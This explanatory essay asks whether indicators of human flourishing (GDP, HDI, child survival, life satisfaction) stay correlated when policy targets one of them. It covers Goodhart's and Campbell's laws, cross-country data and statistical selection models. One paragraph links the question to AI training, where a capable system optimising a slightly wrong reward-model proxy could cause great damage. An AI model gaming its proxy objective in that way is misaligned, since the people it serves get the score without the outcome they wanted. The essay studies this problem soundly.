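# Do Measures of Human Flourishing Stay Correlated When Policy Pushes Hard on One of Them?

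## What is measured, and what it means to push on one measure

Human flourishing is how well people's lives go across domains such as health, happiness, meaning, relationships, learning and material security. Nobody can observe it directly, so governments and researchers use indicators, numbers that each track one aspect of it. Across countries, these indicators mostly rise and fall together. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) sorts countries into four groups by level of development. According to UNDP's *Human Development Index and its components* (2025), life expectancy in the top group was 80.0 years in 2023, adults had spent 12.5 years at school, and national income per person was about $53,000, adjusted for local prices. In the bottom group, the figures were 65.0 years, 4.0 years and about $3,000.

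Richer countries have healthier and better schooled people, but a government that forces up one of these measures will not necessarily improve the others. An indicator becomes a target once somebody attaches rewards, penalties or orders to it, and people then look for ways to raise it. The other measures may rise too, as the comparison between countries would suggest. Or the measures may decouple, meaning that one rises while another stalls or gets worse.

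The same UNDP table already contains reasons for doubt. Costa Ricans could expect to live 80.8 years on an income of $23,417 per head, and Americans 79.3 years on $73,650. Guyana, where oil production began in 2019, had almost the same income per head as Japan ($46,959 against $47,775), but its life expectancy was 70.2 years and Japan's was 84.7.

### The main measures

Gross domestic product (GDP) per capita is the value of what an economy produces in a year, divided by the number of people. UNDP uses a similar measure, gross national income, which counts what residents earn, including from abroad. In a chapter for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, Kanbur, Patel and Stiglitz review the longstanding criticisms that GDP leaves out what people do for one another outside markets, most changes in natural and human capital, and who gets the money.

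UNDP launched the Human Development Index (HDI) in 1990 to broaden the picture. The index combines life expectancy, schooling and income. For each of these UNDP sets a floor and a ceiling, and scores a country by how far it has climbed from one to the other: from 20 to 85 years for life expectancy, for instance, and from $100 to $75,000 for income. Income enters as a logarithm, so that each further dollar adds less. The HDI is the geometric mean of the three scores, that is, the cube root of their product. The worked example in UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) is Benin, where a life expectancy of 60.8 years gives a health score of (60.8 − 20) / (85 − 20) = 0.628. Schooling scores 0.396 and income 0.550, so that

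HDI = (0.628 × 0.396 × 0.550)^(1/3) = 0.515.

If Benin's income doubled while life expectancy and schooling stayed the same, its income score would rise to about 0.655 and its HDI to about 0.546. That would be a large increase. According to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), the world's HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. A rising HDI is therefore weak evidence that its components are rising together. Some of the HDI's correlation with income is also arithmetic, because income is one of those components.

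Mortality measures are narrower. Life expectancy at birth combines the current death rates at every age into one number. Child mortality is the number of children per 1,000 births who die before age five. Deaths are easier to count than most things, but statisticians have to estimate them from surveys where death registers are incomplete.

For schooling, UNDP reports the years that adults have completed and the years that a child now starting school can expect at current enrolment rates. Both measure time in school, so finding out whether pupils learned to read in that time requires tests, either national examinations or international ones such as PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds.

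Surveys measure life evaluation by asking people to imagine a ladder on which 10 is the best possible life for them and 0 the worst, and to say where they stand. The Gallup World Poll typically puts this question to more than 100,000 people in 130 countries each year, as Our World in Data's *Self-reported life satisfaction* explains. Costa Rica does well on this measure too. It came fourth in the latest ranking, summarised in the Happier Lives Institute's *World Happiness Report 2026*, and the United States came 23rd. Multi-domain flourishing indices combine each person's answers about happiness, health, meaning, relationships, money and more. They come closest to flourishing as defined above, but they rely heavily on self-reports.

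Several of these indicators have since become targets. According to Kanbur and colleagues, the HDI set off a competition between countries over their rank. Campaigners could use the rankings to press governments on health and education. After a summit in 2000, the United Nations adopted eight Millennium Development Goals, each with targets. The first was to eradicate extreme poverty and hunger, and one of its targets was to halve, between 1990 and 2015, the share of people living on less than $1.25 a day. The list that replaced them in 2015 has 17 goals and 169 targets, one of which is for GDP in the least developed countries to grow by at least 7% a year.

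### Correlation, and three kinds that people confuse

Two measures correlate when knowing one helps in guessing the other. For example, a chart might show each country as a dot, with income along the bottom and life expectancy up the side. The correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1, summarises how closely the dots follow a straight line and whether that line rises or falls. At 1 the dots lie exactly on a rising line, and at −1 exactly on a falling one. At 0 a straight line drawn through the dots would not help in guessing one measure from the other.

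Two measures can be related even when their correlation coefficient is near zero. UNDP's new Nature Relationship Index scores countries on whether nature is accessible, respected and safeguarded. UNDP's *Global Human Development Progress Derailed* (2026) reports that countries at the bottom of the HDI average 0.62 on this index and those at the top average 0.61, while those in the middle score lowest. Plotted against the HDI, these scores form a shallow U, which a straight line would miss.

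Most claims that good things go together rest on comparing countries at one point in time, such as those in UNDP's top and bottom groups. But countries differ in many ways at once. Those with high incomes also tend to have clean water, working courts and several generations of literate parents, and the comparison cannot show which of these keeps people alive.

One can instead follow a single country over time and check whether its richer years are also its healthier ones. China is the obvious case. *China enters very high human development group* (Shen, 2026) reports that China's HDI reached 0.813 in 2025, making it the first country to move from UNDP's low group to the very high one. Following one country holds constant such things as geography and much of its culture. But any two series that rise for decades will correlate, whatever makes them rise, so China's life expectancy would also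 correlate with its number of mobile phones.

The correlation between income and survival across countries in a single year can also fail to predict how the gaps between countries will change over time. UNDP's *Human Development Report 1990* (1990) found that life expectancy in developing countries had risen from 46 to 62 years over three decades. Their gap with the industrial countries in basic measures such as survival had narrowed considerably, even though the income gap had widened.

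Correlations between individuals are another kind, and national averages cannot reveal them. Two countries could each have a population in which half the people are healthy and half have finished school. The healthy people might be exactly those who finished school in the first country, and exactly those who did not in the second. The national averages would be identical, but the correlation between health and schooling across individuals would be 1 in the first country and −1 in the second. UNDP runs into this limit with its inequality-adjusted HDI, which cannot capture overlapping disadvantages. Doing so would require a single survey with all the data on each person, which UNDP notes is not yet possible for many countries.

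### Why a correlation does not predict what a push will do

Suppose child survival and schooling correlate across countries because a shared cause, a capable state, raises both. Such a state can staff its clinics and pay its teachers on time. In a diagram, arrows run from the capable state to child survival and to schooling, but no arrow connects survival and schooling.

Child survival and schooling rise together across countries because some states are more capable than others. Suppose a donor flies in its own staff and vaccinates every child. Child survival rises, but schooling doesn't change, because the state is no more capable than before and survival has no direct effect on schooling. The correlation across countries was real, but it didn't predict the campaign's effect on schooling.

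Other diagrams would give the same cloud of dots and a different result:

| How the measures connect | What the vaccination campaign does to schooling |
|---|---|
| A capable state raises both | Nothing |
| Healthier children stay in school longer | Raises it |
| Educated mothers keep more of their children alive | Nothing at first, though a schools programme would raise both |
| A capable state raises both, but the ministry pays for the campaign out of the schools budget | Lowers it |

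In the last row, the push itself creates a link that did not exist before, so even a complete account of the past can mislead. A push can also raise both measures, as when a donor makes the state more capable and so strengthens their shared cause. Studying the original correlation more closely can't distinguish these cases. That requires an experiment, a policy that reached some places and not others for reasons unrelated to how they were doing, or solid knowledge of the mechanism.

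The same difficulty arises when comparing citizens of one country or following the country through time. People who fall ill may lose their jobs, which alone would make health and income correlate between people, even if extra income cured no one. Over time, it is hard to know what would have happened anyway. When the Millennium Development Goals expired in 2015, Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, credited them with helping to lift more than a billion people out of extreme poverty. Poverty did fall while the goals were in force, but Kanbur and colleagues point out that claims like Ban's are hard to assess in numbers because it is so difficult to attribute the change to the goals.

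Even before anyone intervenes, growth can be correlated with schooling, and schooling with health, without growth being correlated with health. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) gives an example from basketball. Taller people are better at the game, and so are better coordinated people, but taller people tend to be less well coordinated.

Rewarding a measure makes matters worse, because people change their behaviour to get the reward. Manheim imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so gives marks for the number of questions. Students had been asking questions because they wanted to know something, but many of the new questions come from students who want marks, and those questions take up time the class could have spent learning. The effect depends largely on optimisation pressure, which is how hard and how widely people search for ways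 to raise the target. If questions counted for 2% of the grade, most students would probably carry on as before, but at 80% a sensible student would prepare a list of questions before class.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Economists met this problem in monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began to target the growth of the money stock to control inflation. Each tended to choose the definition of money that had, until then, kept the steadiest relation to national income in cash terms, and hence to inflation. By 1975, many of these relations had broken down. Charles Goodhart, who was an economist at the Bank of England at the time, recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the oil shock and a property boom and bust could have explained some of the breakdown. But he was struck that it seemed worst for the measure each country had targeted.

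The Reserve Bank of Australia lists a paper Goodhart gave at its conference in Sydney in July 1975 as containing the first reference to Goodhart's law. In it he said that any statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant the remark as a joke, and says he based it on only limited observation. The idea overlaps with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people change their behaviour when the authorities change the rules, so relations estimated under the old rules stop holding. Goodhart considers his own version rather more general because it also covers the behaviour of the authorities, who want to be seen to meet the targets they set and may ignore manipulation of the figures when they notice it.

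Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, reached a similar conclusion about social statistics, probably earlier. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976; reprinted as Campbell, 2011) at a conference in Hungary in May 1974. In what he called pessimistic laws, he wrote that the more heavily decision-makers rely on a social indicator, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor.

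His example from policing shows both of these separate kinds of damage. Some American police departments came under pressure over their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers could raise it by not recording a complaint until they had solved the case, which made the statistic inaccurate. They could also offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which the burglar had probably not committed, which made the outcome less just. The first trick was hard to catch because nobody kept an independent record of complaints that could serve as an audit measure, a second measure of the same thing with no rewards attached.

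Campbell found the same pattern in Soviet factories. Total weight and number of items had been useful measures of output until planners made them official goals. Factories judged by weight then made their heaviest products, such as the largest nails, and factories judged by number made the smallest. He took these cases seriously but admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

Two decades later, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the version most people now quote. In *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities, she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper second-class degree, which distinguishes students less as everybody comes to expect one. Her sentence is catchier and more absolute than Goodhart's, which described a tendency. Campbell had written of damage that grows with use. People's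 lives can keep improving even after a measure stops being informative, and none of the three claimed that neglected goals must get worse as the target rises. Nor did any of them estimate how much pressure a measure can take.

Researchers in artificial intelligence care about this question because they train systems to score well on a chosen measure. Nobody has written down what people value in a form that a computer could maximise, so developers use a proxy, an indicator or objective that stands in for something harder to measure. Often the proxy is the score from a reward model, a model trained to predict human judgements. Training then favours whatever raises the score. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes how a metric can help to improve a system up to a point, past which further optimisation is useless or harmful. If the things people value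 easily stop being correlated when one is optimised, a very capable system trained on a slightly wrong version of them could do great damage, but if they stay correlated, training on a decent proxy might improve most of the others too. Governments, donors and school systems have pushed hard on imperfect measures of human welfare for decades, so there is at least some evidence on how such measures behave.

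## How closely measures of flourishing move together before one is targeted

To tell whether pushing on one measure has decoupled it from another, we need to know how closely the two moved together beforehand. If a country's income doubles and its people become no happier, the two measures have decoupled only if they used to rise together. Some pairs of measures are far more closely linked than others. A country's income predicts how well its people eat, but it is a very poor predictor of how satisfied they are with their lives.

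### Income and the basics

In *Economic growth is enough and only economic growth is enough*, the development economists Pritchett and Lewis (2026) argue that any reasonable general measure of how well people's material needs are met will follow GDP per capita closely. They wrote the paper to oppose what they see as a fashion in their field for playing down growth in favour of targeted programmes.

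Pritchett and Lewis call these needs basics. In economic theory, a basic is something, such as food, whose consumption climbs steeply as poor people get richer and then levels off. Selecting measures for this pattern and then reporting that they show it would be circular, so Pritchett and Lewis chose their basics without looking at income. They started from the Legatum Prosperity Index, a large collection of country statistics, and took the 22 elements that cover living conditions, health, education and the natural environment, which combine 82 indicators. They scored each measure from 1 for the worst country to 100 for the best. On under-five mortality in 2018, for example, Somalia scores 1, with 129.4 deaths per 1,000 births, and Finland scores 100, with 2.

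They then correlated each element with each of the other 21 and took the median correlation. An element with a median above 0.6 counted as a basic. Fourteen passed, among them nutrition, shelter, life expectancy, primary and secondary schooling, and services such as water and electricity. The eight that failed were mental health, tertiary education, all five environmental elements, and a single behavioural-risk element covering obesity, smoking and substance use. The threshold is arbitrary, but it falls in a wide gap between the highest median that failed (0.471) and the lowest that passed (0.647).

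Pritchett and Lewis introduced GDP per capita only at this point, fitting a curve for each element to predict a country's score from its income. R-squared is the share of the variation between countries that the curve accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The median R-squared was 0.729 for the basics and 0.153 for the rest. The selection of elements below shows some of the individual results behind these medians. Higher scores are better for every element, so a negative gain means that richer countries do worse.

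| Element | Median correlation with other elements | R-squared with GDP per capita | Predicted gain from 5th to 60th percentile of income | Predicted gain from 60th to 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter | 0.774 | 0.838 | 56.4 | 9.1 |
| Nutrition | 0.794 | 0.732 | 33.8 | 14.7 |
| Life expectancy | 0.778 | 0.654 | 32.1 | 3.9 |
| Primary schooling | 0.776 | 0.555 | 27.9 | −0.6 |
| Preventive health care | 0.647 | 0.336 | 12.3 | 3.3 |
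| Mental health | 0.271 | 0.107 | 13.3 | −6.5 |
| Emissions | −0.056 | 0.072 | −13.5 | −13.5 |
| Behavioural risks | −0.532 | 0.457 | −34.8 | −17.8 |

Richer countries do worse on obesity, smoking and substance use (last row), which is easy to miss if one looks only at the medians. Income accounts for more of the variation in this measure than in vaccination and other preventive care. So some of the non-basics have little to do with income, and at least one gets worse as income rises.

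Pritchett and Lewis combined the 14 basics into a single index for 167 countries. GDP per capita predicted countries' scores with an R-squared of 0.811, which means the predicted and actual scores had a correlation of 0.90. A straight line would have given a correlation of only 0.73, because nearly all the improvement happens at low incomes.

The "enough" in Pritchett and Lewis's title is based on two empty corners of the chart. No country with GDP per capita of about $27,000 or more (in 2017 dollars, adjusted for local prices) scored below 74.3 on the index, and none with about $2,000 or less scored above 42.2. They therefore call high GDP per capita both "empirically sufficient" and "empirically necessary" for a high level of basics. These terms are weaker than they sound because they only describe where countries are on the chart. The corners could be empty because no country can reach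 them, or only because none has yet.

The authors accept one exception, Equatorial Guinea, where a small elite kept the oil money and basics stayed low despite a high GDP. Guyana may be another. It is now about as rich as Japan, but its people live much shorter lives. Its oil boom began after 2018, the year of most of their comparisons. Life expectancy is only one of the basics, and Guyana's may catch up, but so far high income has not been enough there.

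Pritchett and Lewis tried many definitions to find the weakest correlation, an exercise they call data undermining. Economists can often find a strong correlation by doing the opposite, trying many definitions and reporting the best result. In one version of the exercise, Pritchett and Lewis started with an indicator that most people would accept as basic and added the nine indicators most correlated with it. They did this for 15 starting indicators. The weakest result, which started from contraceptive use, still had an R-squared of 0.703.

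A harsher version used 100,000 random draws of one indicator from each of seven domains, including health, education, nutrition and housing. With equal weights, the lowest R-squared between any of these indices and income was 0.625. With random weights as well, the minimum fell to 0.327, but the index that produced it was unrealistic. Almost three quarters of its weight was on wasting (children dangerously thin for their height) and fine-particle pollution, and it treated pollution as about 40 times as important as deaths among adults of working age. Even for this index, income accounted for about a third of the variation.

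### How much of the result is built in

Choosing measures that correlate with one another goes some way towards choosing measures that correlate with income. Suppose shelter has a correlation of 0.9 with GDP per capita, and nutrition has a correlation of 0.8 with shelter. Then the correlation between nutrition and GDP per capita cannot be lower than

0.9 × 0.8 − √[(1 − 0.9²)(1 − 0.8²)] ≈ 0.46,

however the countries happen to be arranged. If nutrition has no connection with income except through whatever it shares with shelter, the figure will be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Once a few members of a tight cluster follow income, the others more or less have to.

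The result also depends on the starting list. An element passes by correlating with most of the others, and most on this list concern living conditions, physical health and schooling. A list dominated by friendship, purpose and mental health might have produced a different cluster, without sanitation. One of the basics, material resources, consists largely of poverty rates, so some of its correlation with GDP is built into the measure, as with the HDI.

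Pritchett and Lewis have decent answers to part of this. When they dropped the selection step and averaged all 82 indicators, including obesity and emissions, the R-squared was still 0.79. They also tested an index that others had built, a measure of basic human needs that contains no income data. It is published by the Social Progress Imperative, which wants governments to look beyond economic indicators, and its R-squared with GDP per capita was 0.833.

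The 100,000 random indices did not depend on intercorrelation, but the researchers drew them all from 36 indicators they had already judged to be plausible basics, and every index included a poverty rate. The exercise shows that the result does not depend on which basics one picks or, within reason, on how one weights them. It could not have shown that flourishing in general follows income, and the researchers, who deliberately left out happiness and life satisfaction, do not say that it does.

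Averaging also makes the relationship with income look stronger, because quirks in one indicator tend to cancel quirks in another. The index follows income more closely than 13 of its 14 components do. Governments and donors usually target a single indicator, such as vaccination or school completion, rather than a whole index, and one indicator can diverge from income much more than the index can.

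By 2018, some of these indicators had already been policy targets for years. The Millennium Development Goals, for example, covered child mortality and primary schooling. Donors have paid for vaccines and classrooms in countries that could not have afforded them, which may be why preventive care and primary schooling have some of the weakest links to income among the basics. Pritchett and Lewis did not test this explanation. But because several of the measures in their data had been targeted for so long, a baseline unaffected by such efforts probably does not exist.

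### Levels and changes

Although the paper's title refers to growth, all its regressions compare levels between rich and poor countries. Earlier work that followed countries over time found much less consistent results. In *Life during Growth*, Easterly (1999) assembled 81 indicators of the quality of life at up to four dates between 1960 and 1990, covering democracy, war and inequality between the sexes as well as the basics. For each indicator, Easterly tested whether income had a positive and statistically significant effect, and whether that effect was larger than the effect of time, meaning the change that occurred whether or not a country grew.

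When he compared levels of income, 32 of the 81 indicators passed. When he compared each country only with itself, 10 passed. When he used changes between dates, with a statistical technique meant to isolate the effect of growth, 6 of 69 passed.

Growth may still have helped the other 63, since an indicator could fail because growth helped it but time helped it more. Cheap vaccines and oral rehydration salts spread to countries with stagnant economies, and Easterly suggested that worldwide progress may matter more than growth at home for many indicators. That would fit UNDP's finding that the gap in survival narrowed while the gap in income widened. Easterly also suggested that growth affects people's lives after a long and variable delay.

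Pritchett and Lewis think Easterly mistook imprecise estimates for a weak relationship. Ten years of growth changes a country's income little compared with the differences between countries. A country that grows at 4% a year instead of 2% ends the decade about 21% richer than it would have been, whereas the average income in the second-richest fifth of countries is 13 times that in the poorest fifth. Estimates based on such small changes will be noisy even when the underlying relationship is strong. The relationship is also curved, and improvements lag behind income. In earlier work on child mortality, Pritchett and a colleague looked at changes over 50 or 100 years and found almost exactly the same pattern as across countries.

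This is a fair reply on precision, but two of Easterly's points still hold. Fewer than half of his indicators passed even in levels, where there is plenty of variation. Fifty years is also a long time to wait. A relationship that appears over a century can be real and still be of little use to a finance minister trying to predict how five years of faster growth will affect infant deaths.

Other work comparing levels with changes tends to support Easterly. *Modern Economic Growth and Quality of Life* (2007) reports a strong association in nearly all international comparisons, but notes that the historical record often contradicts it. An OECD study of long-run growth (2018) concluded that growth improved well-being to very different degrees across countries and eras, and sometimes not at all. In the World Bank's *The Quality of Growth*, GDP growth was correlated with falling poverty, falling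 infant mortality and longer lives, although some of these correlations were much stronger than others. It was also correlated with higher carbon dioxide emissions. Its other links to changes in human development were not statistically significant. The measures that improved with growth are close to the ones Pritchett and Lewis call basics, so the disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest.

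None of this shows what causes what, and Pritchett and Lewis do not test it. They instead argue from the theory of consumer demand that people who value food and shelter highly will buy more of them when they have more money, so it would be very odd if richer countries did not have more of both. This argument is convincing for things that households buy, but weaker for sewers, vaccination campaigns and schools, which usually need a working government.

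In *National Development Delivers*, Pritchett (2021) tried to explain countries' scores on the Social Progress Index, which combines 58 non-economic indicators. A productive economy, a capable administration and a government responsive to its citizens together accounted for essentially all the variation. Growth mattered most in poor countries and for basic needs, less for social inclusion and the environment, and not at all for physical safety. State capability mattered more where the public sector had to supply the service.

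Countries with productive economies also tend to have capable states. In a regression on GDP per capita alone, like the one in the 2026 paper, the estimated effect of income will therefore include some of the effect of the state. The 0.90 correlation is consistent with income paying for basics directly, and with a capable state being a shared cause of income and basics. Most likely both are true, in proportions that differ from one basic to the next.

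Pritchett and Lewis also show, in a simulation, that the link between growth and basics depends on who gets the extra income. They make what they call a heroic assumption that basics respond to income within a country as they do between countries. In Brazil, which is very unequal, 1% growth favouring the poor would raise basics by about 0.95%, and 1% growth favouring the rich would raise them by about 0.35%. In Ethiopia, where almost everyone is poor, the figures are 0.50% and 0.45%. A government that raised GDP by enriching those at the top could therefore weaken the usual link substantially in Brazil but hardly at all in Ethiopia.

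### What people say about their own lives

Subjective measures of flourishing behave differently. In the Global Flourishing Study, Gallup surveys the same people in 22 countries over several years. Lomas, Koga and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures*, analysed the first wave, which had 202,898 respondents and interviews mostly from 2023. Every respondent answered the ladder question and rated how satisfied they were with life as a whole and how happy they usually felt, all on a scale from 0 to 10.

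One might expect such similar questions to give much the same answer about national income. They did not:

| Question | Correlation with GDP per capita | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder | 0.58 | 0.21 to 0.80 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.05 | −0.38 to 0.46 |
| Happiness | −0.08 | −0.48 to 0.36 |

The intervals are wide because each correlation rests on only 22 pairs of numbers, one pair per country, and interviewing more people in each country would hardly narrow them. The interval for life satisfaction includes both moderate positive and moderate negative correlations, and it overlaps with the interval for the ladder between 0.21 and 0.46. We can say with some confidence that neither life satisfaction nor happiness follows income across these countries nearly as closely as the basics do. A curved relationship, like the one that made a straight line a poor fit for basics, doesn't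 seem to explain the difference, since correlations based on countries' ranks were almost the same.

Individual countries make the pattern easier to see. The United States, the richest of the 22, came sixth on the ladder but thirteenth for life satisfaction and twelfth for happiness. Indonesia, with less than a fifth of the American income per head, came fifth on the ladder and first for both life satisfaction and happiness. Turkey, with nearly three times Indonesia's income, came last for both. Egypt came third for life satisfaction but second from bottom on the ladder and for happiness. Differences in language and in how people use a scale could explain some of these results, and Lomas and colleagues list translation among the study's limitations.

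They have a plausible account of why the ladder stands apart. Research on how people interpret the question suggests that the image of a ladder makes them think of power, achievement and success, and they then judge their lives in those terms. The link between the ladder and income is in any case well established in larger samples. Using Gallup data from more than 150 countries, Layard (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, found that doubling an individual's income goes with a score about 0.3 points higher, other things being equal. (The paradox of the title, that growth does not necessarily raise a country's average happiness, concerns changes over time.)

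Whether well-being follows national income depends to a surprising degree on the survey question. Rich countries will look better in rankings based on the ladder question than in rankings based on life satisfaction, and a government judged by the ladder would have more reason to pursue growth.

Comparing Sweden with Indonesia suggests which parts of life may explain the difference. Sweden ranked second on the ladder but only near the middle on the other questions. Lomas and colleagues cite an analysis of Gallup data from about 145 countries in which Sweden ranked first for having enough money for shelter and Indonesia ranked 93rd. Indonesia ranked first for volunteering and fifth for opportunities to make friends, while Sweden ranked 109th and 23rd. Two countries prove little, but Sweden illustrates how a society can rank near the top on material security and far lower on volunteering.

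### Links between one person's health, money and purpose

National averages leave out most of the variation in how people feel. In the Global Flourishing Study, differences between countries accounted for roughly 10% of the variation in ladder scores, 8% in life satisfaction and 6% in happiness. The rest was among people in the same country.

Among those people, the measures of flourishing were all positively correlated, though loosely. The survey included 12 questions on six domains of flourishing: happiness and satisfaction, health, meaning, character, relationships, and financial and material security. Lomas and colleagues calculated the correlations between the answers within each country and then pooled them. Two questions about the same domain usually had the highest correlations, such as 0.70 for two about relationships and 0.69 for happiness and life satisfaction. Correlations across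 domains were lower, and those involving money were the lowest.

| Pair of answers | Correlation between individuals |
|---|---|
| Life satisfaction and feeling that life is worthwhile | 0.61 |
| Physical health and mental health | 0.53 |
| Life satisfaction and satisfaction with relationships | 0.46 |
| Life satisfaction and a sense of purpose | 0.42 |
| Life satisfaction and financial security | 0.35 |
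| Physical health and financial security | 0.26 |
| Purpose and financial security | 0.22 |
| Willingness to delay gratification and financial security | 0.13 |

A correlation of 0.22 means that differences in financial security account for about 5% of the differences in purpose, so many people have one without the other. These correlations have errors in both directions. Some respondents pick high numbers for everything, which raises the correlations, while single questions measure something like purpose only roughly, which lowers them.

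Financial security correlates with life satisfaction between individuals (0.35), but GDP per capita does not appear to correlate with it between countries (0.05). The results could differ because people compare themselves with their neighbours, or because a country's GDP is a poor measure of how many residents worry about the rent. Evidence about individuals is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a whole country gets richer.

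Schooling belongs firmly among the basics in comparisons between countries, but it makes very little difference to satisfaction in comparisons between people. Those with at least 16 years of education averaged 7.00 out of 10 for life satisfaction, and those with 8 years or fewer averaged 6.84. The gap on the ladder was larger, at 6.64 against 6.20. Unemployment made far more difference than schooling, with people who were out of work and looking for a job averaging 5.97 for satisfaction, compared with 6.89 among employees.

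Shared causes probably explain some of the links between domains. Adults who remembered having excellent health as children scored 0.40 points higher on the ladder than those who remembered good health, 0.46 points higher on life satisfaction and 0.50 points higher on happiness, after adjusting for other features of their childhoods. Those who reported childhood abuse scored lower on all three. If childhood conditions affect many parts of adult life, those parts will correlate even if improving one of them in adulthood does nothing for the others. However, contented people may remember their childhoods more favorably. A single wave of interviews also cannot show whether a gain in one domain comes before a gain in another. Annual waves running to 2027 should let researchers check the order, which would be better evidence, though weaker than an experiment.

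In the cases that follow, how closely the measures moved together beforehand matters as much as the results. Nutrition, shelter, water, sanitation, child survival and basic schooling are strongly correlated with one another and with income across countries. If a government raises one of them and the rest don't change, that is unusual, and the policy is a plausible cause. Life satisfaction, happiness, purpose and character were only loosely correlated with income, so an economic boom that leaves them unchanged may not have weakened any link. Obesity and emissions already tended to rise with GDP, so a further rise alongside GDP continues the earlier pattern.

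## What theory predicts when one of several correlated measures is pushed

Suppose two measures of flourishing, A and B, have a correlation of 0.9, about the same as the correlation between GDP per capita and the index of basics, and someone starts pushing on A. Depending on the model, B then improves almost as much as A, stops improving, or falls as far as it can. The predictions differ mainly because the models assume different kinds of push.

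### Choosing by one measure

The mildest push is to choose among things that already exist without changing them. For example, a foundation might fund only the top 1 in 1,000 clinics by their results on A. If A and B both follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), and each is measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from its average, these clinics all score above 3.09 on A.

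The chosen clinics average 3.37 on A. With normally distributed measures, the best guess for a clinic's B is 0.9 times its A, so these clinics average 0.9 × 3.37 = 3.03 on B. Choosing on B directly would have given an average of 3.37 on B, so the foundation achieved 90% of what was possible by choosing on A.

Among the chosen clinics, however, the correlation between A and B is only 0.47. They all have nearly the same A, with a standard deviation of 0.260 instead of 1. B still varies a good deal, with a standard deviation of 0.495, because choosing on A does nothing to the part of B that is unrelated to A. The new correlation is 0.9 × 0.260 / 0.495 ≈ 0.47. It keeps falling as the foundation gets choosier:

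| Share of clinics kept | Average A | Average B | Correlation among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Top 1 in 10 | 1.75 | 1.58 | 0.65 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 3.37 | 3.03 | 0.47 |
| Top 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.95 | 4.45 | 0.36 |

An analyst who saw only the chosen clinics would conclude that A is a mediocre guide to B. That would be correct for those clinics, but choosing by A still raised B by three standard deviations. Showing that a push did harm therefore requires evidence that B fell, or at least that it ended up lower than it would have without the push, and a weaker correlation doesn't establish either.

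The same arithmetic applies to weakly correlated measures. In the Global Flourishing Study, financial security and a sense of purpose had a correlation of 0.22 across individuals. If both were normally distributed, the most financially secure person in 1,000 would typically be about 0.74 standard deviations above average in sense of purpose, a small gain for such strict selection.

### When extreme scores are mostly error

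These results depend on the bell curve, which makes extreme values very rare. Some quantities, such as wealth, have heavier tails. Many people are a thousand times as rich as the average adult, though nobody is ten times as tall. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied how heavy tails affect selection. In their basic model, the measure equals the goal plus an error that is independent of the goal. They examined how the goal changes as the cutoff on the measure rises.

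With normal errors, the goal keeps rising. With exponential errors, which have a somewhat heavier tail, and a goal that can only range from 0 to 1, the goal rises and then levels off. Past that point, stricter selection only increases the errors. With power-law errors, whose tail is heavier still, the goal rises, peaks and then falls, because very large power-law errors tend to overshoot the cutoff by a lot. The higher the score, the more likely it is to come from a very large error, and such errors happen to poor cases as well as good ones.

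In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's graphs of the normal and power-law cases, the measure and the goal start with a correlation above 0.99, but the goal climbs steadily in one graph and collapses in the other. So a policymaker who sees a nearly perfect correlation before anyone selects on the measure still cannot tell which curve the goal will follow.

In the power-law case, very strict selection returns the goal to its average before any selection, the same result as choosing at random. The goal cannot fall lower as long as the errors are independent of it, because a good case is always at least as likely as a bad one to clear the cutoff. "Harmful" here therefore means losing gains already made.

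El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. With a correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than roughly the top half can be counterproductive. With 0.99 the limit is about the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely takes a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is useful only to someone who already knows that the errors are heavy-tailed. The foundation in the example above had normal errors, and it did well with a correlation of 0.9 even when selecting 1 in a million. If the goal has a heavier tail than the errors, extreme scores become more trustworthy. For example, if a few health programmes are hundreds of times better than the rest, an astonishing result is more likely to be genuine.

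The goal can end up below where it started only if the errors are linked to it. If the worst hospitals were also the most willing to falsify their waiting times, they would report the best figures, and a ministry that rewarded the best figures would be rewarding the worst hospitals. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case of this type in which the goal falls without limit. The errors in their case average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal. They differ only in their tails, which are heaviest where the goal is worst.

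Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied linked errors more generally and sorted the possible outcomes by what happens to the goal:

| Outcome | What happens as selection on the measure gets stricter |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The measure stays informative and the goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation goes to zero but the goal still approaches its maximum |
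| Weak | The goal stays short of its maximum, however strict the selection |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

The clinics were a benign case, in which the average goal keeps rising with the cutoff. Majka and El-Mhamdi proved that this still holds when a normally distributed goal is correlated with normally distributed errors, as long as the goal varies more than the errors do. If the goal has variance *a*, the errors have variance *b*, and their covariance is *c*, then the average goal approaches (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*) times the cutoff as the cutoff rises.

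They also found a strong case, in which the errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be large when the goal is low. Making the tail of the errors lighter made the goal fall faster, the reverse of the pattern for independent errors. This suggests that how errors are linked to the goal can matter more than how extreme they get.

The two papers use "strong" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang apply it whenever the correlation between measure and goal turns negative among the top scores, which can happen with independent errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi count that case as weak, because the goal never falls to its minimum.

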